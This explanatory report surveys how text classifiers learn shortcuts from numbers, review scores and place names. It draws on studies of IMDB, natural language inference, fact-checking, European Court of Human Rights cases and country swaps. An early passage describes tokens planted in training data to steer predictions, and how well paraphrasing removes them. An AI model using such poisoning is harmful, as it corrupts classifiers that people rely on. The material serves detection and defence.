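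In a second series with other tokens, far more survived paraphrasing. On the same film reviews, three of four paraphrasing models kept "Houston" in 51% to 77% of texts and "10%" in 43% to 79%. The fourth, Gemma, kept few of either, but it often failed to produce a usable paraphrase. In eight configurations where more than three quarters of the tokens survived, the planted token changed between 62% and 85% of predictions. Grammar checkers removed even fewer tokens, leaving roughly 70% to 95% in place, as expected of programs designed to correct errors and otherwise preserve the wording. Paraphrasing is thus a weak defence against planted names and figures, because a good paraphrase is supposed to keep them.

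### How far planted tokens resemble natural ones

A planted date differs from a natural shortcut in strength. Mateos Salles and colleagues describe strength by *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows the token is present:

H(label | token) = − Σ P(label | token) × log₂ P(label | token)

With two labels, a token's label entropy runs from 0, when the token determines the label, to 1, when it gives no information about the label. A date planted in only one class has an entropy of 0. If 75% of the texts containing "Leeds" are positive, its entropy is 0.81, and for the numeral 2, at 55%, it is 0.99. In the four datasets the researchers used, few if any tokens had an entropy near 0 before any planting. They take this as a sign that one token rarely determines the label in well-made data.

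The planted dates also appeared in at least a quarter of the texts of one class, while most place names appear in a tiny fraction. The dates were inserted between arbitrary words, whereas a place name belongs in its sentence, and this changes how each competes with the rest of the review for influence on the prediction. The figure of 24,686 predictions out of 25,000 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of a single token.

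However, natural shortcuts can be stronger than the entropy plots suggest. "Canada" at 94% has an entropy of about 0.33, and "Spielberg" at 92% has about 0.40, and nobody planted either. The plots also omit tokens that occur in fewer than 50 texts, which include most place names and exact figures. The actors' names in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment are the closer comparison, since they appeared where a name naturally would and occurred in 1% of the reviews or fewer. A name in 24 reviews, all with the same label, was enough to lower the classifier's score by about 11 points. Such a name is too rare to appear in the entropy plots or to pass Gardner and colleagues' test on a full vocabulary.

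## Numbers that change predictions

A classifier receives a number as one or more tokens, and tokenisers split numbers less consistently than they split words. Many build their vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. *Assessing the Importance of Frequency versus Compositionality for Subword-based Tokenization in NMT* (2023) explains that this keeps common words whole. Early tokenisers treated numbers the same way, and according to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) they used whichever numbers the merges happened to produce. BERT's tokeniser uses a related method with much the same result, so a common year has its own token while a rare long number is split into pieces.

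Newer model families follow fixed rules. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the Qwen models and early Llama models split every number into single digits, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Applied to three numbers that might occur in a review, the schemes give roughly this (a space marks a token boundary):

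| Scheme | "8/10" | "1987" | "3,412" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency (BERT) | 8 / 10 | 1987 | 3 , 412 (412 may split again) |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 8 / 10 | 198 7 | 3 , 412 |
| Single digits | 8 / 1 0 | 1 9 8 7 | 3 , 4 1 2 |

Under the first scheme, 1987 can become associated with a label in the same way as "Leeds", because it is a single token with its own representation. Under the second, every year from 1980 to 1989 begins with the token 198, so if reviews of 1980s films leaned positive, that token would be skewed towards the positive label even if no single year had enough reviews to show a skew. With single digits, the 8 in "8/10" is the same token as the 8 in "1987" or "8 of us went", and the model has to use the surrounding tokens to distinguish them.

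That makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't prevent it. The planted dates in the previous section, such as 2014-09-25, also spanned several tokens, and the classifier still followed them. Most research on splitting numbers measures arithmetic instead of classification. For example, adding commas to long numbers, which makes the three-digit groups line up from the right, sharply reduced arithmetic errors. How much the splitting scheme affects label shortcuts can so far only be inferred. For an analyst, counting whole numbers in the original text is more useful than counting tokens, which would mix years, scores and fragments of prices.

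### Scores in film reviews

The best-documented numerical shortcut is in IMDB, a widely used collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Some reviewers include their score out of ten in the text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, came across the effect of these scores on predictions while building a general tool for explaining them. Their classifier, a RoBERTa-large model, was 95.9% accurate on test reviews.

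The tool searches for the smallest edit that reverses a prediction. It blanks out the words the classifier's output is most sensitive to, and a second language model, trained for this purpose, fills the blanks with text that suits the opposite label. The tool tries different amounts of blanking and keeps the smallest edit that works. One review praised the acting, the characters and the plot, and ended with "7/10". Changing that score to "4/10" switched the prediction to negative, even though everything else in the review was still praise.

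To see whether this was a fluke, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, in which an edit to at most 5% of the words had been enough. They then ranked tokens by how much more often the tool removed or inserted them than their frequency in the reviews would suggest. The top five in each group were:

| Direction of the edit | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
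| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the twenty entries are numbers, and when the tool made a review negative, four of the five tokens it removed most disproportionately were scores. This is good evidence that the classifier responds to scores, but it doesn't show how often a score determines the prediction. The tool searches for weak points, and the 902 reviews are those in which it found an easy one. The ranking also measures disproportion, so a token can top the list while appearing in few reviews. Ross and colleagues report a "flip rate" of 100% for IMDB, but this means only that the tool always found some edit that changed the prediction, so it can't be compared with the flip rate after a fixed edit to a number.

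In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews, used 2,000 more for validation, and chose 100 test reviews that all contained a score. They edited each score in three fixed ways and counted the predictions that changed. The last column gives 95% intervals calculated for this report, using the ordinary method for a proportion measured on 100 cases.

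| Edit to the score | Predictions changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 9% | 5% to 16% |
| Replaced by ten minus the score (8 becomes 2) | 34% | 25% to 44% |
| Set to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% | 29% to 48% |

With only 100 reviews, the true rate for the second edit could be 25% or well over 40%. The difference between 34% and 38% is four reviews and could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an extreme score does more damage than a merely inverted one. The difference between deleting and inverting is far too large to be chance. The intervals also don't account for how much the rates would vary if the same model were trained again or on another 5,000 reviews, which the experiment did not measure.

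At least 25 of the 100 reviews kept their label when the score was removed but changed label when it was inverted. In those reviews, the classifier could get the sentiment from the prose, but a contradictory score overrode it. Ross and colleagues suggest that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text and rely on the score alone. That may be true of the review with the 7/10, but not of most of the reviews that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested, since about two thirds of the predictions stayed the same when the score was inverted.

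Their experiment didn't include deleting random words from the reviews as a control for the effect of editing. They did run a similar control for a classifier of toxic tweets, where masking a random token changed 1.8% of predictions. A single random word probably matters less in a film review, which is much longer than a tweet, so the 9% for deletion is unlikely to come from editing alone, but this is an informed guess.

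### When a score is honest evidence

A classifier's use of these numbers isn't obviously a fault. A reviewer who writes "8/10" is stating an opinion of the film more precisely than most adjectives could. The labels in IMDB also come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so a score in the text often repeats the rating behind the label, which makes it the most reliable token in the review.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call the score an artefact because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from free text that doesn't explicitly contain the label. As with Gardner and colleagues' example of "amazing", whether the score counts as an artefact depends on the classifier's purpose. A company sorting its own reviews has no reason to object to a classifier that uses the scores, but a researcher who reports 95.9% as a measure of understanding does, and so does an engineer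 who plans to run the classifier on forum posts, where people rarely give scores.

Eisenstein's criterion is whether the right label would change if only this token were different, and for review scores the answer depends on the rest of the review. In an invented review that reads "Saw it on Tuesday. 3/10." the score is the only evidence, so changing it to 9/10 changes the right label. If three paragraphs of warm praise end in 8/10, changing the score to 2/10 makes the review contradict itself, and a reader would probably suspect a typo. The experiments did not include human labels for the reviews with inverted scores, so some of the 34% may be cases in which a careful reader would also have hesitated. Deleting the score is the cleaner edit because it leaves a coherent review whose author held the same opinion, although in a very short review it can remove all the evidence.

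A classifier can misuse scores even where they are fair evidence. In the rankings by Ross and colleagues, the bare token 4 appears alongside 4/10. The tool removed 4 to make reviews positive and inserted it to make them negative. Some of those 4s presumably came from phrases such as "4 out of 10". But if the classifier has learned that 4 generally signals a negative review, it will misread "4 out of 5" and "4 stars", and it may mark down a review because the writer went with 4 friends. Varying the scale and the thing counted while keeping the opinion the same would test for this.

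Neither experiment tested numbers that aren't evidence for the label, such as a film's release year or running time. These are closer to the "2 nights" in the invented hotel review. The IMDB results show that a fine-tuned classifier can rely heavily on a number that really does predict the label, but not how much it relies on a year that just happens to appear more often with one label.

### Vague quantities in inference

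In natural language inference, the tokens suspected of being shortcuts are mostly words that replace numbers. In SNLI, the first sentence of each pair is an image caption, and crowd workers wrote three second sentences for it, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, computed the PMI of every word with each label, adding 100 to the raw counts to keep rare words from topping the list. "Least" had the second-highest PMI with entailment in SNLI. In MultiNLI, a later dataset with texts from more varied sources, "some" and "various" were among the top five words for entailment.

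They attribute this to a habit of the crowd workers. Making a caption vaguer is a quick way to write a sentence that must be true. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote that "at least three people" were there. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example changed "two dogs" running through a field to "animals outdoors", without the number.

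The correlation is well established, but the evidence that models use it is indirect. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI example. It chose the right label for 67.0% of examples, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The best of three inference models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the test examples the simple classifier had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. That gap suggests that the full models use clues in the second sentence, but those clues include negation, sentence length and words for purpose as well as vague quantities. The study did not measure how much each clue contributed or test whether changing a number changed the prediction.

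In the same example, a suitable edit would change "at least three people" to "at least nine people". There are three people on the loading dock, so the caption entails the first phrase but not the second. A model that compares the quantities should drop the entailment label after this edit, while one that treats "at least" as a sign of entailment would keep it. The failure here would be a prediction that stays the same, unlike in a hotel review, where the failure is a prediction that changes.

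Whether a number should affect a prediction depends on its role in the sentence. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) sorts a harder set of inference examples by the reasoning they need, and distinguishes cardinal and ordinal numbers, counting, and numbers used as names. In "Player 37 scored the goal", the number is used as a name. The sentence implies that a player scored whether the number is 37 or 12, but the number determines the answer if the second sentence in the pair is about the player's shirt number. Ignoring every number or treating every number as relevant would therefore be wrong for some inference examples.

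### Numbers in claims worth checking

Fact-checkers can't examine everything politicians say, so they use classifiers to pick out statements worth checking. ClaimBuster, one of the first such systems, learned from hand-labelled transcripts of United States presidential debates. Sheikhi, Opdahl and colleagues (2023), in *Making Sense of Nonsense*, report that ClaimBuster's builders found two grammatical features, past-tense verbs and cardinal numbers, more useful than any others for spotting check-worthy statements. *QMUL-SDS at CheckThat! 2020* (2020) cites an earlier proposal to use numeric expressions as a strong baseline for finding claims, and adds them to a BERT-based classifier of tweets about COVID-19.

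The correlation makes sense because fact-checkers can look up a statistic, but as with the film scores, this reason covers only some cases. "I have 2 daughters" contains a number but is rarely worth checking. The debate labellers marked "He did not take that position on Tibet" as check-worthy, although it contains no number.

Sheikhi and colleagues give some examples of how this affects predictions. They trained two fairly simple neural networks, without pretraining, on 11,056 debate statements, a quarter of them check-worthy. They then removed words from each statement, starting with the least important, and stopped just before the prediction changed. For the statement "we have spent over $600 billion so far, soon to be $1 trillion", the convolutional network needed only the token "600" to keep the check-worthy label. The other network needed eight words, including "600". For the sentence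 about Tibet, they could remove every word without changing either network's prediction. An empty text normally counts as not check-worthy, so both networks had most likely missed that claim.

This effect on a prediction was demonstrated for only one sentence, in a small network. The study also fine-tuned a compact BERT model, which reached an F1 score of 0.82 on full statements, but did not test how it responds to numbers. The correlation in the debate data therefore has strong support, but its influence on a pretrained classifier is still a plausible guess. An analyst could test for that influence by rewriting check-worthy statements without their figures ("we have spent hundreds of billions") and adding irrelevant figures to small talk. Swapping $600 billion for $700 billion would reveal little, because both versions need checking and a classifier that reacts to any number would label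 both correctly.

### Number edits since 2025

Few published studies test number edits on current language models, and the two most relevant come from the same pair of researchers in Stavanger. Both study fact verification, where a model receives a claim and some evidence and decides whether the claim is true. In this task, numbers are legitimate evidence almost by definition.

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took real claims that fact-checkers had judged, located the numbers with a named-entity recogniser, edited them in six ways, and checked the results by hand. Three of the edits have a version that keeps a true claim true: writing digits as words, rounding with "about", and giving a range around the figure. They prompted models to judge the claims, with no fine-tuning. Spelling out the digits changed accuracy on true claims by less than 3 percentage points for ten of the eleven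 configurations, so these models mostly treat 12 and "twelve" as the same.

Ranges caused far more trouble. When "25 percent" became "between 20 and 30 percent", the models often called a true claim false:

| Model | Drop on true claims, answering directly | Drop with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.1 points | 7.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 14.1 points | 8.2 points |

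Each row compares the model's accuracy on 188 edited claims with its accuracy on unedited ones. Reasoning before the answer helped all three models, and GPT-5, which always reasons, lost only 2.8 points. These are net changes in accuracy, so they understate the number of changed predictions if some went from wrong to right. They also provide little evidence about frequency shortcuts, because none of these models had learned from a fine-tuning set to associate ranges with false claims, and some of the errors may come from applying a strict standard for what supports a claim.

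In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on unedited claims and evidence, using a memory-saving form of LoRA at rank 32. They then tested it on true claims whose number had been replaced with one that contradicted the evidence, so the correct label changed to false. For example, "The US unemployment rate fell to 3.5%" might become "fell to six percent" while the evidence still gave 3.5%. The last column shows the range of accuracy across four kinds of edit: a different number in words, a different rounded number, a range that excludes the true figure, and a random number.

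| Model | True claims, unedited | Number reworded, claim still true | Number changed, claim now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted | 78.1% | 80.3% | 86% to 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 74.7% | 73.6% | 86% to 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 86.4% | 84.9% | 70% to 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on unedited claims | 95.8% | 95.8% | 7% to 13% |

Fine-tuning improved the model on ordinary true claims but made it much worse at noticing wrong numbers. Before fine-tuning, it caught most of the altered numbers. Afterwards, it accepted around nine in ten. Each result comes from one training run and 139 to 216 edited claims, but the drop is too large to be due to chance in sampling. The tokeniser can't explain it either, because Qwen splits numbers into single digits and the untuned model did far better with the same tokens.

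Aarnes and Setty's explanation is that training on unedited claims teaches the model to confirm claims that look true, because the training data contains no plausible claims whose numbers disagree with the evidence. The fine-tuned model still recognised 96.8% of the original false claims as false, so it must have been separating true from false mostly by something other than the figures, perhaps the topic or wording of the claims, though the experiment doesn't identify what. If so, the shortcut was in the other words, and the model had learned to ignore the number, which was the relevant evidence. When Aarnes and Setty mixed edited claims into the training data, accuracy on altered claims rose above 95%.

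The two researchers also tested negative numbers and hidden ones. Replacing a figure with "#" signs brought even GPT-5.4 Pro down to 17.0%, but that result depends on their debatable choice to count a true claim as false when its number is hidden. Such a claim could equally be called impossible to verify.

The Qwen3 model fine-tuned on unedited claims hardly ever changes its verdict on a true claim when the number in it changes. If it is used as a fact-checker, a politician can misquote the unemployment rate by several points and still receive a verdict of "true". The same stability would be desirable in a sentiment classifier for hotel reviews.

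## Place names that change predictions

A place name can become correlated with a label because of how people collected the training texts. Messages for a flood classifier, for example, have to be collected during floods. If most of the urgent ones came from a flood in Carlisle and the non-urgent ones from a milder flood in York, "Carlisle" becomes a sign of urgency, and the classifier may overfit to that one flood. The choice of sources can have the same effect. If a team takes its true news stories from a Yorkshire newspaper and its fake ones from websites that mostly write about Washington, "Leeds" predicts that a story is true. A broader sample would remove both correlations.

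A third cause is harder to remove, because a label can really be more common in some places than in others. If hotels in one town are better than hotels in another, collecting more reviews will only confirm the correlation. The best-studied example comes from law.

### Respondent states at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict the outcome of a case from the court's own statement of the facts. In their data, the mix of respondent states (the governments complained about) differed between cases with a violation and cases without one. They explain that people bring certain kinds of complaint more often against a small number of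 governments.

Their figures show how this can tie a country to an outcome. In one of their two datasets, the court found a violation in 85% of the cases that alleged a breach of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, but in only 31% of those that alleged discrimination under Article 14. If one state faced 80 complaints about fair trials and 20 about discrimination, and another faced the reverse, the court would at those rates find about 74 violations by the first and 42 by the second, even though it treated both identically on each article. A classifier could learn to predict a violation from the first state's name, although judges may not base a ruling on which government is accused.

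The way the court writes its documents adds further shortcuts. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" in the other dataset, 2,608 were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on formal grounds. Almost all of these open with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information sits in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. As a result, the word "represented" occurs in 68% of the "no violation" texts and 17% of the others. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the predicted label flipped.

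The court numbers its paragraphs continuously, so the omitted section also makes the facts of an admissible case start at a higher number. The first paragraph number averages 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in the rest. A classifier trained with these numbers scored 81.2 on macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the labels, here on a scale of 0 to 100). When Santosh and colleagues removed the numbers from the test texts only, its score fell to 51.2. They deleted paragraph numbers from the training texts of all their later models.

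To find other distracting words, the researchers trained small decision trees, which are much simpler than BERT and predict the outcome from whether particular words are present. They then removed the words the trees had used and trained new trees. After several rounds, they had a list of predictive words, excluding very rare ones. A co-author who is a legal expert on the court sorted the list into genuine and spurious words. She counted a word as genuine if it could, by itself, enter into legal reasoning. She classed "religious" as spurious because the legally relevant word in "religious freedom" is "freedom". For the basic violation task, the spurious words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph".

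None of the expert's lists includes a country. The researchers took the respondent state from the case records and treated it, like length, as a property of the whole document. This makes sense because a reader can often infer the state from cities, courts and surnames even if the text never names it.

### Training a model to lose track of the country

Santosh and colleagues then used *adversarial training* to keep the model from using the state. Their classifier has two parts. An extractor, built on a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts, turns the case into a list of numbers, and a final classifier predicts the outcome from that list. They added a discriminator, which predicts the respondent state from the same list. Training improves the discriminator in the usual way, but it adjusts the extractor and the outcome classifier to minimise

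L(outcome) − λ · L(state)

where L is the loss for each prediction and λ sets the weight of the second term. The minus sign rewards the extractor for making the state hard to predict. In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the discriminator reverses the sign of the corrections that come back from the discriminator. The place names stay in the text, but the extractor learns to produce a representation that reveals less about them.

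They measured agreement with legal experts by paragraph. If an expert marked five paragraphs of a case as relevant, the score was the share of the model's five most influential paragraphs that the expert had marked. The table compares models trained with and without the state discriminator, all without paragraph numbers.

| Task | Macro-F1, without | Macro-F1, with | Agreement, random choice | Agreement, without | Agreement, with |
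|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation? | 82.7 | 81.2 | 28.2% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| Which articles did the applicant allege? | 66.9 | 66.6 | 36.7% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 58.4 | 56.4 | 36.7% | 41.9% | 43.6% |
| Same, given the allegations | 67.3 | 66.9 | 36.7% | 41.9% | 43.2% |

Hiding the state lowered F1 by 0.3 to 2 points and raised agreement by 1 to 2 points. Each agreement score rests on at most 50 cases and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gain from hiding the state alone is weak evidence, even though agreement rose in all four tasks. The researchers also trained a model with discriminators for the state, the document's length and the spurious words together. Its agreement rose to between 34% and 46%, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the four tasks. Its F1 fell by at most about a point, and rose by 2 points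 when the model also received the allegations.

The expert also rated how well the highlighted words in 40 cases supported the prediction, without knowing which model had highlighted them. On a scale from −2 to 2, the combined model's highlights averaged 0.55 and those of the model without discriminators averaged 0.15. However, experts had marked fewer than half of the paragraphs that most influenced the combined model, and choosing paragraphs at random would have done only 6 to 9 points worse.

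On most measures, hiding the state lowered accuracy more than hiding the length or the spurious words did. One possible reason is that the test cases come from the same court, so the state still helps to predict their outcomes, and a model that ignores it gets fewer right. But some legally relevant facts are also tied to particular states, such as prison overcrowding, which Santosh and colleagues mention as a problem specific to some of them. An extractor that has to conceal the country may obscure these facts too. The scores don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show how strongly a given country affects a prediction, because the researchers did not replace the state in a case and run the classifier again.

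### Where the review was written

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect more directly with a controlled experiment in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They added a sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo" to the start of each text and made the type of place depend on the label. For Yelp reviews, the sentence named a country in none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. In the rest, it named a city. They did the same with short online comments labelled with one of four emotions.

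The training texts used 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test texts used 46 other countries and 40 other cities. A classifier therefore couldn't succeed by memorising names. It had to learn that countries as a group went with high ratings and cities with low ones. Zhou and colleagues compared performance on test texts with the same pattern and on texts with the pattern reversed:

| Macro-F1 | Yelp, same pattern | Yelp, reversed | Emotions, same pattern | Emotions, reversed |
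|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.2 | 31.8 | 84.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 45.9 | 41.6 | 74.0 | 72.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 43.1 | 36.2 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 68.9 | 67.1 | 77.8 | 76.7 |

BERT's score on both datasets fell by about half, even though the shortcut was far from perfect. If all five ratings are equally common, a program given only whether the place is a country or a city can get at most 40% of the Yelp ratings right. This result is the clearest evidence that a fine-tuned model can learn that a whole type of place name appears more often with some labels, and apply that pattern to names absent from the training set. Pretraining probably makes this possible because it gives country names similar representations, as the neighbours of "Canada" showed.

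The Llama models, also fine-tuned on the altered texts, depended much less on the place. The two Llama 2 models had low Yelp scores, which suggests that they had learned the task poorly, so their small drops are hard to interpret. Llama 3, however, beat BERT on the normal Yelp texts and lost only 1.8 points when the pattern reversed. But larger models can still depend heavily on simple shortcuts. When the planted signal was the word "honestly", Llama 3 lost 22.9 points on the emotion data, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 56.2 points on Yelp. The larger models may have learned the single word more easily than the distinction between countries and cities, or the fixed opening sentence may have been easy to ignore.

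A method called A2R, which first selects the sentences that justify the label, lost only 0.4 points on the Yelp reviews. The loss was small because the place name was in a separate sentence, which A2R could drop without losing the opinion. It could not do this with a phrase like "the best breakfast in Leeds", where the name and the opinion are in the same sentence.

### Swapping one name for another

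The studies so far either measured a natural skew without swapping names or planted an artificial one. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, swapped names in ordinary test sentences. They used a named-entity recogniser to find the names and corrected its output by hand. They then replaced each name with a random one of the same type, up to 50 times per text, and counted a text as stable only if its prediction never changed. The models were all based on BERT:

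| Task | Names replaced | Texts | Share with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Countries | 82 | 37% |
| Grammar correction | People | 328 | 25% |
| Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases | Organisations | 218 | 13% |
| Finding which phrases refer to the same person | People | 210 | 87% |

The grammar model did not change the verb in a sentence about countries "such as Greece or Bulgaria" whose economy "relies" on tourism. When the countries were Oman and Venezuela, it changed "relies" to "rely", although the grammar of the sentence was the same. Choosing the least favourable country for every sentence lowered the model's score from 47.9 to 32.1, and choosing the most favourable raised it to 51.5.

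These shares overstate how often a single swap matters, because a text that changed once in 50 attempts counts the same as one that changed every time. Grammar correction also gives the model many chances to change something, because its output is a whole sentence instead of one label. The 37% amounts to 30 sentences, and the true rate could be from about 27% to 47%. The higher rate for countries than for people is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the two rates also come from different sentences and lists of names.

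Only the paraphrase task assigns one label per text, and Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test place names there. If skewed counts in the fine-tuning data caused the instability, performance on this task should depend on which names occurred in that data, but they found no strong relationship. The model did better with "Facebook", which never occurred in the training set, than with "Microsoft", which occurred in more than 30 sentence pairs. The researchers suspect that associations from pretraining are the cause. A changed prediction after a swap shows that the model is sensitive to the name, but not that it learned a frequency shortcut during fine-tuning.

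Researchers have tested sentiment and hate-speech classifiers mostly with names of people. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) took 8,891 random English tweets and replaced the names of people in them with common names from various countries. (They write "country names" in the abstract, but they replaced names of people, not places.) They ran four widely used classifiers built on RoBERTa and a related multilingual model. Moroccan names increased the number of tweets classified as angry by 60% and reduced the number classified as optimistic by 33%. British names increased these numbers by 2.7% and 0.6%, respectively.

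British names increased the number of tweets classified as hateful by 23.5%, and Moroccan names by 2%. Few tweets were classified as hateful to begin with, so the 23.5% increase reduced the number of non-hateful tweets by only 0.2%, or about two tweets in a thousand. Every country's names also made the tweets look more negative than the originals, which the researchers attribute to names that did not suit their tweets. The differences between countries are therefore more informative than any one country's change from the original tweets.

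A name can also dominate one model's prediction but not another's. In *COBA*, a study of data augmentation, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied an attribution method to a favourable review of a film about the fictional detective Nancy Drew. The most important word for BERT was "Nancy", while the important words for RoBERTa included "enjoyed" and "succeeded". If one model is sensitive to "Leeds", another model trained on the same reviews may not be.

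### Country swaps in newer models

More recent studies mostly use large language models as classifiers without fine-tuning them. Any effect of a place name on these models' predictions comes from earlier training, so the studies show what a model may already associate with a place before it is fine-tuned on skewed data.

*Does Country Matter?* (Munira and Kabir, 2026) contains the most direct country swap. Munira and Kabir used two open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, to classify whether people from a district in Bangladesh had chronic kidney disease, based on short lists of facts such as age group, diabetes and high blood pressure. For the 156 people whom both models classified correctly, they then changed only the country, trying 25 alternatives.

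Changing only the country name caused Qwen3 to miss up to 15 of the 65 people with the disease (23%), depending on the country. Mistral's predictions changed less, and both models still classified nearly all of the 91 healthy people as healthy.

Selecting only cases that the model had classified correctly exaggerates the problem somewhat, because any changed prediction had to be an error and almost any edit to the prompt would probably change a few borderline predictions. It also makes the significance test less meaningful. The study used McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. Among sick people the model had already identified, predictions could change only to "healthy", so six changes are enough for significance at the 5% level. The stability of the healthy group suggests that the other countries shifted Qwen3's predictions towards "healthy" instead of just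 adding noise, unless those cases were simply easier.

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested six *decision models*, language models that output a probability for each candidate label instead of writing an answer. The models rated 2,000 locations around the world on the intelligence, work ethic, morality, likability and attractiveness of their residents. Although nothing in the input could justify different ratings, all six models gave lower ratings to poorer places, with poverty measured by infant mortality, whether the input was a place name, map coordinates or both.

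The bias score multiplies the correlation with infant mortality by the spread of the ratings, so a model that rates every place about the same will score close to zero even if the correlation is strong. When given the fullest description of each place, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored −0.05 on intelligence, against −0.45 to −0.84 for the other five models. It rated nearly every place about 5.0, but the small differences that remained still correlated with infant mortality. If someone turned these ratings into two labels with a cut-off near 5.0, those differences could decide the label.

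Wongso and colleagues conclude that the models inherited most of this bias from the language models they were built on. The further training that turned those into decision models sometimes added to it. One base model, Gemma 4, was nearly unbiased on attractiveness and morality, but both decision models built on it were more biased on these topics. The experiment doesn't show whether place names were skewed in the added training data or whether the training brought out associations that were already there.

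A model can be right to react to a swapped country name, though, because the swap may make an attribution false. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that models favoured some countries' versions when assessing conflicting national accounts of historical events. Instructions to be unbiased helped only a little. Swapping the labels that showed which country held which view sometimes increased the bias, but sometimes the models detected that the labels did not fit.

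Random swaps can create such contradictions by accident. *What is in a name?* (2025), which measures how names affect *text embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), replaces each country with a random one on the assumption that the meaning stays the same. One swap by Balasubramanian and colleagues turned "Port-Said, Egypt" into "Port-Said, China". This change is harmless in a test of grammar, but a fact-checking model should react to it.

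### When the place is evidence

An emergency service may need to make two decisions about one message, such as this invented one: "Water is coming under the door, my mother can't get upstairs, Mill Lane, Carlisle." One classifier decides how urgent the message is, and another decides which control room should receive it. If "Carlisle" becomes "Hull", the control room must change but the urgency should not. An engineer therefore has to set the expected result of a place-name swap separately for each decision.

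Urgency can sometimes depend on the place as well. If a dam has just failed above Carlisle, an ambiguous message from there deserves more attention than the same words from Hull. Here the place changes how likely an emergency is before anyone considers the rest of the message. Bayes' rule states how much such background information should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

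The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs when the label is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a patient's symptoms are four times as common in people with kidney disease as in people without it. The patient's probability of having the disease is then 31% in a country where 10% of people have it, and 50% in a country where 20% do. A doctor could therefore be right to reach different conclusions about patients with the same symptoms in the two countries.

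By this reasoning, the changes that Munira and Kabir observed would be defensible if they followed the prevalence of kidney disease, even though the clinical facts stayed the same. But countries with similar disease patterns or health systems did not produce similar changes, and the researchers suspect that the groupings reflect how each model represents the country names.

The decision models also rated some features of places fairly accurately. Wongso and colleagues had them rate population density, night-time lighting and the share of built-up land. When the input was a place name, the rank correlation with the true figures was 0.69 to 0.87. With coordinates alone, it was 0.40 or less for every model except GPT-6 Luna. Masking the place name would have removed information these tasks depend on, whereas in the ratings of residents' intelligence it would have removed only a source of prejudice.

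When a place really does affect how likely a label is, an engineer can supply that information separately. Wongso and colleagues did this for photographs of plants and animals. For each species, they multiplied the probability a decision model gave from the image by the probability a model of where species occur gave from the location. On one set of photographs, this raised the accuracy of the four open models by 25 to 27 percentage points, compared with 5 to 7 from adding the coordinates to the prompt. A flood service could likewise keep current local risk in a table and combine it with the output of a classifier that judges the message without the town's name. Staff would only have to update the table when the next flood comes.

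Whether a classifier should use the respondent state to predict court decisions depends on the purpose of the prediction. A researcher forecasting next year's number of violations can reasonably use it, because the differences between states are real. A lawyer who wants to know which facts support a complaint cannot use it, and a judge must not, even if it would make the prediction more accurate.

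## How to test whether a classifier relies on numbers or places

A classifier could have learned to use any number or place name that appears disproportionately often with one label in its training data, but testing whether it does requires examining its predictions. For a full test, the analyst lists these tokens, checks which ones the model's output is sensitive to, edits those in texts where the correct label doesn't depend on them, and compares the resulting changes in predictions with the changes caused by an equally small edit to another word.

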